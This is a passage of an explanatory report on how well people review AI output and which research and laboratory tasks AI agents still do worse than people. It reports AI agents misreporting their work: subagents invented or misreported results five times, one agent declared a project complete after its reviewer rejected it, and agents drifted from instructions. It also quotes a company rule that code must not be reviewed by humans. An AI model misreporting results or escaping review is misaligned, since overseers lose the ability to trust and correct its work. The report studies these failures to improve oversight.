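The trial tested the two kinds of warning together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial, where the models may share a mistake and the light beside it would be green. In the trial, the researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones.

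*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who had not. This is evidence against assuming that doctors copy AI output in every setting, but the trial planted no errors, so it did not measure how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

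### What happened when programmers doubled their output

Research and development has fewer controlled trials of this kind, but software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what. A programmer usually submits new code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

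| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a pull request carefully before approving it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

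He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse, because they miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The results could mean that the lost reviews had caught little, that automated reviews replaced them adequately, or that the damage will take longer to appear. The study followed one company with generous AI budgets, and it measured how much review took place, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes reviewers caught.

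*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI development projects at 224 organisations, and counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use had been reviewed. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower than that of other contributors before coding agents came into use, at about 50 per cent, so automation explains only part of the difference.

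Some teams have deliberately abandoned human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers in the same study used AI to help them review. They said it improved quality and speed, but they did not report less difficulty keeping up.

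AI help can also direct a reviewer's attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. This help increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and it saved them no time.

People who oversee AI agents may not notice that their own checking has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Many were highly confident after missing one, and they remained so after seeing the outcome of the previous round. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest a visible failure makes people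 more careful only briefly.

### When a person and an AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with a machine's advice. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the current generation of AI. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

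When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

One set of experiments shows how this happens. Participants used the same kind of interface for different tasks, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in both tasks described below.

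| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When classifying birds, people corrected far more of the AI's errors than they introduced. With the hotel reviews, they introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent and doctors without one scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

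Later work has complicated these findings but not overturned them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found it again in experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

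The right comparison depends on why a person is involved. If the law reserves a decision to a person, the company cannot use the AI alone, so it should compare people's decisions with and without AI advice, which generally improves them. If the person is there only to catch errors, the company should compare the reviewed output with the AI's unreviewed output, because a review that makes the results worse would then have no purpose.

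The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Giving an inspector only the tablets that a model marks as undecided is one such division. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found signs that it also helps to tell participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with this feedback. Without it, AI explanations were associated with worse combined performance (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but too uncertain to rule out no effect. No study had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Still, a reviewer will probably learn little about a system's weaknesses if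 nobody tells them which approvals were wrong.

### How to design a review that works

A member of the quality team could judge independently of the deviation tool by reading the incident and choosing a rating before seeing the tool's. If the two ratings differed, the case would go to a second person. However, the reviewer would have to do the whole task again. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A company could therefore limit this method to a random sample of deviations, such as one in ten, and any that carry a high risk.

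The reviewer also needs evidence not written by the AI. Bainbridge repeats a suggestion that control rooms should wire the most important instruments directly to their displays and use computer-generated displays for the detail. In a laboratory, the reviewer would open the instrument's raw data and run the analysis code, as well as read the AI's summary. It is less clear which kinds of supporting evidence are worth a reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), on AI-written code, calls for experiments on whether records of a change's origin, test logs or stated reasons improve review.

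Checking evidence takes time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, though some may have done so because they had already noticed something odd. A company should decide how many minutes a proper check takes and limit each reviewer's load accordingly. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

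An AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. One likely reason for such a difference is that some systems are better at flagging their probable errors.

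Reviewers who find an error must also be able to act on it. In *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, a trade column on clinical research, Ballerini (2026) warns that junior staff may hesitate to challenge a system that seems authoritative, and that a reviewer may assume the system is responsible. Managers can help by letting reviewers stop the work without permission, and by not penalizing them when a refusal causes a missed deadline.

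Ballerini suggests tracking how often reviewers override the AI. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because if a month passes without an override, the AI may have been right every time or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

Reviewing many outputs together can reveal errors that no single output would. Suppose that one in ten deviations at the packaging site is really high-risk. Even with perfect ratings, a batch of five deviations would have none rated high 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A batch of 60 would have none only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.9⁶⁰), so somebody should investigate if that happens. The company also has to compare the right groups. In the real case, it saw the pattern when it separated the ratings by site, and an average across all sites could have hidden it.

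Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, applied the same idea to research. They analysed 103 papers by an autonomous research system and automated reviews of each paper. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and inadequate statistical tests were more common in low-scoring papers. A scientist who knows this can look for those faults first. But the pattern depends on what the automated reviewer noticed, and Pal and Mueller say their tool cannot replace expert review.

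### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company cannot calculate the share of the AI's errors that its reviewers catch from its ordinary records, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. It can instead plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A manufacturer could use the results to meet draft Annex 22's requirement to monitor operators when their review makes up for limited testing of a model.

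Suppose the company in the antibiotic project has AI write reports on its laboratory experiments. It plants 50 errors among them, and the reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent. With only 50 errors, luck could have made the result better or worse than the reviewers' true rate. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

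Here *p* is the measured catch rate, 0.6, *n* is the number of planted errors, 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 0.593 ± 0.131, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46 to 72 per cent. If the company planted 200 errors and the reviewers caught 120, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 per cent.

The company can then estimate how many real errors get through. If 20 of every 1,000 AI reports are wrong, reviewers with a catch rate of 60 per cent will find 12 and miss eight. Given the interval, they will miss between about six and 11. The company should also count false alarms. If the reviewers send back 5 per cent of the 980 sound reports, they reject 49 of them to catch the 12 bad ones.

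As with the tablet defects, the total may conceal large differences between kinds of error:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Figure that differs from the raw data | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Conclusion that the data do not support | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

These reviewers are good at checking references but miss most unsupported conclusions. The company could raise the overall catch rate to 90 per cent by planting only invented references, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. It should therefore plant errors that resemble the AI's known mistakes and report the catch rate for each kind. Even a sample of ten errors of one kind is enough to justify a closer look if reviewers catch only two.

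A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two people each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 84 per cent, since both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. Giving both reviewers the same planted errors shows how many the second catches that the first missed.

The company has to choose how often to plant errors. If it plants an error in one of every ten reports, reviewers will expect errors and may check more carefully than they normally would. If it plants one in every hundred, the test is more realistic, but the company needs 5,000 reports to test 50 errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one soon after they decide, would reduce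 this problem. Revealing the errors would also give reviewers the feedback that most of the experiments lacked.

The company must make sure that no planted error ends up in a real decision. The safest approach is to plant the errors in copies of reports, list them separately, and remove the copies before anyone relies on them. For batch records and other regulated documents, the company should run the test outside the live system, because a false entry there would itself breach the quality rules.

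## Which research tasks does AI still do worse than people?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person tends to improve an AI's results only at tasks that people do better. A company that puts people in the loop because AI does some tasks worse therefore needs to know which tasks those are. Laboratory work adds the difficulty of handling real materials, but much of a project happens on a computer, from choosing the question to judging the result.

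To show that AI does a research task worse than people, somebody has to give the same task to an AI system and a qualified person, and mark both results by the same standard. This is easy when a program can do the marking, so researchers have mostly tested AI on such tasks. Decisions at the start and end of a project are harder to mark, and there is less evidence about them.

### Choosing the question

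Scientists use the term *research taste* for the ability to pick a question worth studying. This ability is hard to test because years may pass before anyone knows whether a choice was good. If the antibiotic company picks one bacterium and the project fails, the company never learns how the other candidates would have turned out.

In an experiment from 19 August to 12 November 2026, about 900 AI agents from 35 laboratories did research on alphaXiv, a platform for preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, people set the general directions, supplied the computing power and fixed the budgets. The agents formed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and produced 936 studies with code and data attached. Within those directions, they often chose familiar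 topics and small variations on existing tests. Many human papers are also small variations on earlier ones, so this alone doesn't show that AI is worse than people at choosing what to study.

People also choose the research questions at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. Because this measures only what researchers delegate, it doesn't show that the agents are unable to plan.

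In November OpenAI published the views of its researchers, who thought they were still better than AI agents at picking promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) doubted that this advantage would last long. Researchers may overrate their own taste, and nobody compared their choices with an agent's.

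Some experiments suggest that experts are worse at predicting research results than they think. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81 per cent of the time on average, and the experts 63 per cent. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts and language models which of two ideas for improving an AI system had scored higher on benchmarks. A language model trained for the purpose was right 64 per cent of the time. The experts, at 49 per cent, and language models without that training did no better than chance.

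A scientist choosing between two drug targets makes this kind of guess, so AI could already help with that part of the decision. But both experiments supplied the two options and had a known answer. Neither tested whether a model can recognize a question worth years of work.

### Forming hypotheses

AI can produce hypotheses faster than any team can test them, so the doubt is about whether they are new. In the alphaXiv experiment, two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and a set of comparable human preprints without knowing which were which. The scores are out of 10:

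| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 | +2.02 |
| Evidence for the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 | +2.09 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 | −0.40 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 | −0.30 |

The agents' lead in rigour is about five times their deficit in novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a starker contrast, with the agents introducing "far fewer novel concepts" than people. The two findings are compatible because a paper can score reasonably well for novelty by applying a known concept to a new case.

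The scores came from AI judges, which may prefer text written by AI. A general preference would raise the agents' scores on every criterion, making their lead in rigour look too large and their deficit in novelty look too small. The novelty result is therefore more believable than the rigour result, unless the judges also associate human writing with originality.

AI's research ideas can seem more novel than experts' ideas but hold up less well when someone carries them out. A proposal can seem original because nobody has yet discovered why it doesn't work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) had more than 100 language-processing researchers write or review proposals, and the reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly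 assigned proposal. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell far more than ratings of the experts' ideas, and ended up lower on several measures.

Those two studies used older models, but doubts about novelty have continued. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) involved working scientists in an evaluation they call the largest to date, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

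OpenAI's interviews with its staff offer some evidence from real projects. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026), researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

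### Planning the work and changing the plan

A good hypothesis also needs an experiment that can test it, and someone has to decide what to do when the experiment fails. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down a central research question from their work. An AI agent then worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the original researchers graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

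Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. It uses a real, open-ended question whose answer the agent can't have found online or in its training data, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

One question, called Personas, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other, called TabPFN, was how to build a warning system for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The system had to detect when the model was losing accuracy on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers.

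Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. Each had a $3,000 budget for using the model and separate computing power for experiments. The agents could search the web, hand work to subagents and send their drafts to several AI reviewers.

The original authors gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection). Kirgis and colleagues trace the results to five failures: poor judgement of what a publishable paper requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

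The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them mostly on small synthetic or hand-picked data sets, and dropped a hypothesis as soon as one of these weak tests went against it. Because they started with their most ambitious idea, each rejection left them with a less interesting one. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

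The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. A researcher could have designed a stronger test or started again, but the agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind would work. It could have started a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents to start afresh, though it regularly used them for other jobs.

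Criticism didn't help much either. When AI reviewers found a basic flaw, the agents usually added a caveat or weakened their claims without changing the experiment.

Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it seems to plan as if it worked at human speed.

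The agents also forgot their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. On a project lasting days, an agent has to repeatedly summarize its earlier work, and the summaries can leave out the rules.

This is strong evidence about two runs, but several things could have lowered the scores. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They had spent months on the question, while the agents had six days. The agents had to deliver a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. A bug also reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context.

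In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. One member also co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. They say they spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, and they released the logs and reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

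The agents' software is another possible cause. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news item, quotes Cong Lu, who helped create AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. He thinks software with tighter controls would easily have fixed some of the problems.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with different software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its money too quickly, using up its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of those two days trying out hypotheses and had little left for a proper test of the best one. It found a data set with real changes in the data, which the first agent had hardly used, but it also produced no new contribution.

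More capable models may do better. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. But the planning failures appeared in every run, which suggests that people should decide when to abandon an approach until someone shows that a newer agent can.

### Writing code and running experiments

The same agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and collected outside reviews by email. The only technical fault they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that controlled them, although nine of 11 surveyed co-authors had predicted before the runs that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

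OpenAI has published figures for a much larger number of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rates varied widely with the type of work:

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
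|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs trained models for users | 25% |

Between August and October, the rates for broader categories were 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

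These figures come from OpenAI, the company that makes the agents. According to its September report, an AI classifier used records of the agents' work to judge whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they also leave out many of the tasks whose success is hardest to judge. OpenAI also reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

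It is also unclear how much of the rise in the success rate since March comes from better agents. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers stopped giving them tasks they were likely to fail, but it would understate the improvement if researchers began giving them more ambitious ones.

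The table shows how often somebody has to step in or redo the work, which is three times in four for the software that runs trained models. It doesn't show that people are better at these tasks, because OpenAI did not publish a human success rate for comparison. A skilled engineer given four hours to write complicated software would sometimes fail too.

In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They were choosing between two kinds of help, so the poll doesn't show that the model could work without them.

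### Analysing and interpreting the data

A correct analysis can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The most detailed evidence of this concerns Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a data set and an objective. It then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses, and writes a report in which every statement cites code or a paper.

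In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports. The results differed by the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Findings from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines findings into an interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

A reader who trusted the report's interpretations as much as its calculations would be misled about four times in ten. Edison Scientific evaluated its own product, so it had no motive to exaggerate the weakness. But the sample is small, the system dates from 2025, and the scientists did not check human reports in the same way. People also overinterpret data, so the evaluation is better evidence of which statements need checking than of a gap between Kosmos and a good scientist.

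The TabPFN agent tried a few internal signals that did not work and concluded that no internal signal could. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, considered this error of interpretation disqualifying. The agent's own detector also performed much worse on real data than on artificial data. Its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even correct calculations could be a poor guide to how well the detector would work in practice.

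The agents were careful with their numbers, though. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent supervising them caught all five. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better.

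This seems to conflict with the alphaXiv scores, where the agents' papers supported their claims with evidence better than human ones did. One reason may be that an agent that shrinks its claim after each criticism ends up with one its evidence supports, even if few people would care about it. The judges also differed. Nguyen had spent months on the question and could see which approaches the agent had failed to try, whereas the AI judges on alphaXiv assessed 202 papers.

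### Judging the result

Judging finished research takes two skills. One is finding mistakes, and AI is becoming good at it. One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research* on alphaXiv, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code and reran the experiments, which exposed errors that nobody could have seen in the text alone. The organisers say the agents also found substantial errors in papers that people had already published.

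Human reviewers rarely do as much. NeurIPS asks them to examine the central argument but does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it also gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The "qualified person" in the definition of a capability gap is therefore a fairly low standard for this task.

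AI also does worse than people at judging how much a flaw matters and whether a result is worth having. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation noticed many of the flaws that the original authors later considered fatal, such as hand-picked data. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. The agent's own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. When the reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

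Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to produce better research. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would check whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

OpenAI's researchers told the company that the agents they use lack research taste, and that some of the agents' output is poor enough to need close review before anyone builds on it. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. On alphaXiv, people had to go through the agents' publications to find the results that deserved attention.

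Conference acceptance does not reliably settle the matter. AI Scientist, a system Cong Lu helped create, produced three papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider points out that the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so a mediocre graduate student might have done as well. Jeff Clune, who led the work, calls the papers "okay but not great". He thinks some of the ideas were truly creative but the execution was weak, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse with a later system. Execution may have improved a great deal since then, or the two groups may judge ideas by different standards.

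### Tasks with an automatic test of success

AI tends to trail people least where a program can check the result and most where people have to decide what counts as good. Kirgis and colleagues list several recent projects in which agents matched or beat people at AI research tasks with a fixed scoring measure. In one, agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. In another, they found better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers, outperforming a limited human baseline.

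An automatic test helps because the agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that score well, so it doesn't have to pick the good ones in advance. According to Journal du Net's *Agents de code*, OpenAI's engineers advise users to give a coding agent a goal with an explicit criterion for success, such as a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

According to the same article, OpenAI told several teams of agents to try radically different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. The company claims to have solved it, but the article offers no independent confirmation. A hard proof usually needs original ideas, so the computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI released in October are evidence that AI can have them. They suggest that an agent can be inventive when it can reliably check which of its ideas work.

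But OpenAI's figures only partly fit the pattern. Engineers can test software that runs trained models, yet the agents succeeded at that work only a quarter of the time. They did far better at communication, where quality is largely a matter of opinion. The software tests may be slow or miss some of the ways it can fail, or the work may be harder. Tasks differ in length, difficulty and how many examples the model saw in training, as well as in whether a program can check them. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to give agents the same task with and without an automatic test.

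The evidence is also weaker for judgement, where the case for keeping a person matters most. It consists mainly of two shadow evaluations, scores from AI judges, and researchers' opinions of their own skills. The experiments on predicting results are evidence against a human advantage, because a specially trained model beat experts at what many scientists would call judgement. Even if AI does have worse judgement, that need not slow a laboratory down much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an estimate by the research organisation METR that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably in large part because AI is doing research on AI.

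For the antibiotic project, the evidence is good enough to guide how scientists spend their time, but not to predict how long that guidance will remain valid. An agent can write the analysis code, run it and check the figures, with tests to catch its errors. A scientist should choose the question, decide when a failing approach has been tested fairly, and read the agent's interpretation more sceptically than its calculations.

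## How much laboratory work can run without a person?

An AI agent can do most of the computing in the antibiotic project, but a person or a robot still has to mix the chemicals, heat them and measure the result. Some self-driving laboratories now do this for days at a time. They work best when experiments use liquids and standard instruments, and when an instrument can measure how well each result meets the goal. Other work still needs people, either because robots cannot do it or because a mistake would be dangerous or expensive.

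### From a goal to the next experiment

Suppose the company wants the recipe that produces the most antibiotic. A self-driving laboratory would work in a loop:

1. A planning program proposes a recipe, with amounts, temperatures and times.
2. Another program translates the recipe into commands that each instrument accepts.
3. Robots move the samples between instruments that mix, heat and separate them.
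4. A measuring instrument records how much antibiotic the recipe produced.
5. The planner uses the result to choose the next recipe, and stops when it reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

Older automation lacked the fifth step. *ChemOS*, an early description of software for such laboratories, contrasts them with combinatorial chemistry, in which researchers design the whole series of experiments before it starts.

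The planner has to weigh recipes that look good against recipes it knows little about. One common rule gives every untried recipe a score:

*score = predicted yield + k × uncertainty*

Say the planner predicts a yield of 90 per cent for recipe A, give or take 1 point, and 87 per cent for recipe B, give or take 4. If *k* is 2, A scores 92 and B scores 95, so the robots try B. If *k* were 0, the planner would choose A and might never test B, even if B were better.

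Written lab instructions often leave out steps that a robot needs spelled out. A chemist who reads "keep the sample at 39 degrees" knows to close the tube first, but a robot needs a separate command for the lid. In June 2026 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) published AutoLabs, an agent that translates instructions into commands for a robot used in battery research. The robot mixes, heats, stirs and filters, and according to PNNL (2026) it lets researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand.

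### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles the full cycle of DNA experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe its six AI agents in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. Four of the agents plan the experiment, search the literature, suggest improvements and keep track of reagents. The other two write the control code, run it and check the results.

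The agents depend on a simplified description of each instrument, which the programming agent derives from technical documents. For a machine that heats samples, the description consists of two commands, "set temperature" and "start". Without these descriptions, the agent produced only pseudocode that no instrument could run. With them, it inferred on its own that the robot should close the tubes. It also detected that its code had left out a reagent transfer, an error that would have made the instruments process empty wells.

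In the longest test, a user asked AutoDNA to store a sentence in DNA and read it back. The agents converted the sentence into 78 strands of eight DNA letters each, and the robots synthesised, stored and sequenced them. The cycle took 162.9 hours, almost a week, and involved 25 instruments and 9,365 steps. The decoded sentence matched the original. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the final version on 4 November 2026. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, an article for WirelessWire News, reports 11,382 instrument operations in that version.

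AutoDNA also improved its own method for making DNA. The user asked for the highest yield first and the shortest time second. Over several rounds, the agents changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and increased the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, which raised the yield of each step from 93 to 98 per cent. They then shortened the reaction and stopped when the yield fell slightly.

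A final check found an average of 97.7 per cent per step. Wu and colleagues call this comparable to a published result that human experts had optimised, but the two were not tested side by side on the same equipment. The strands were also very short. At 97.7 per cent per step, about 83 per cent of eight-letter strands are complete (0.977⁸), but only about 10 per cent of 100-letter strands would be (0.977¹⁰⁰). In a separate test, AutoDNA and people checked the same eight samples for a genetic sequence and agreed on which were positive.

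People restocked the reagents during the week-long run and, according to Nakamura, also maintain the equipment. These are the two chores in the title of Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). The title does not count the work people did before the first prompt, when they chose, bought and connected more than 20 kinds of instrument. Nakamura adds that the experiments show what AutoDNA can do in a prepared laboratory, not in research generally.

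### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique makes proteins with a cell's machinery but without living cells, and its reactions contain too many ingredients for anyone to try every combination.

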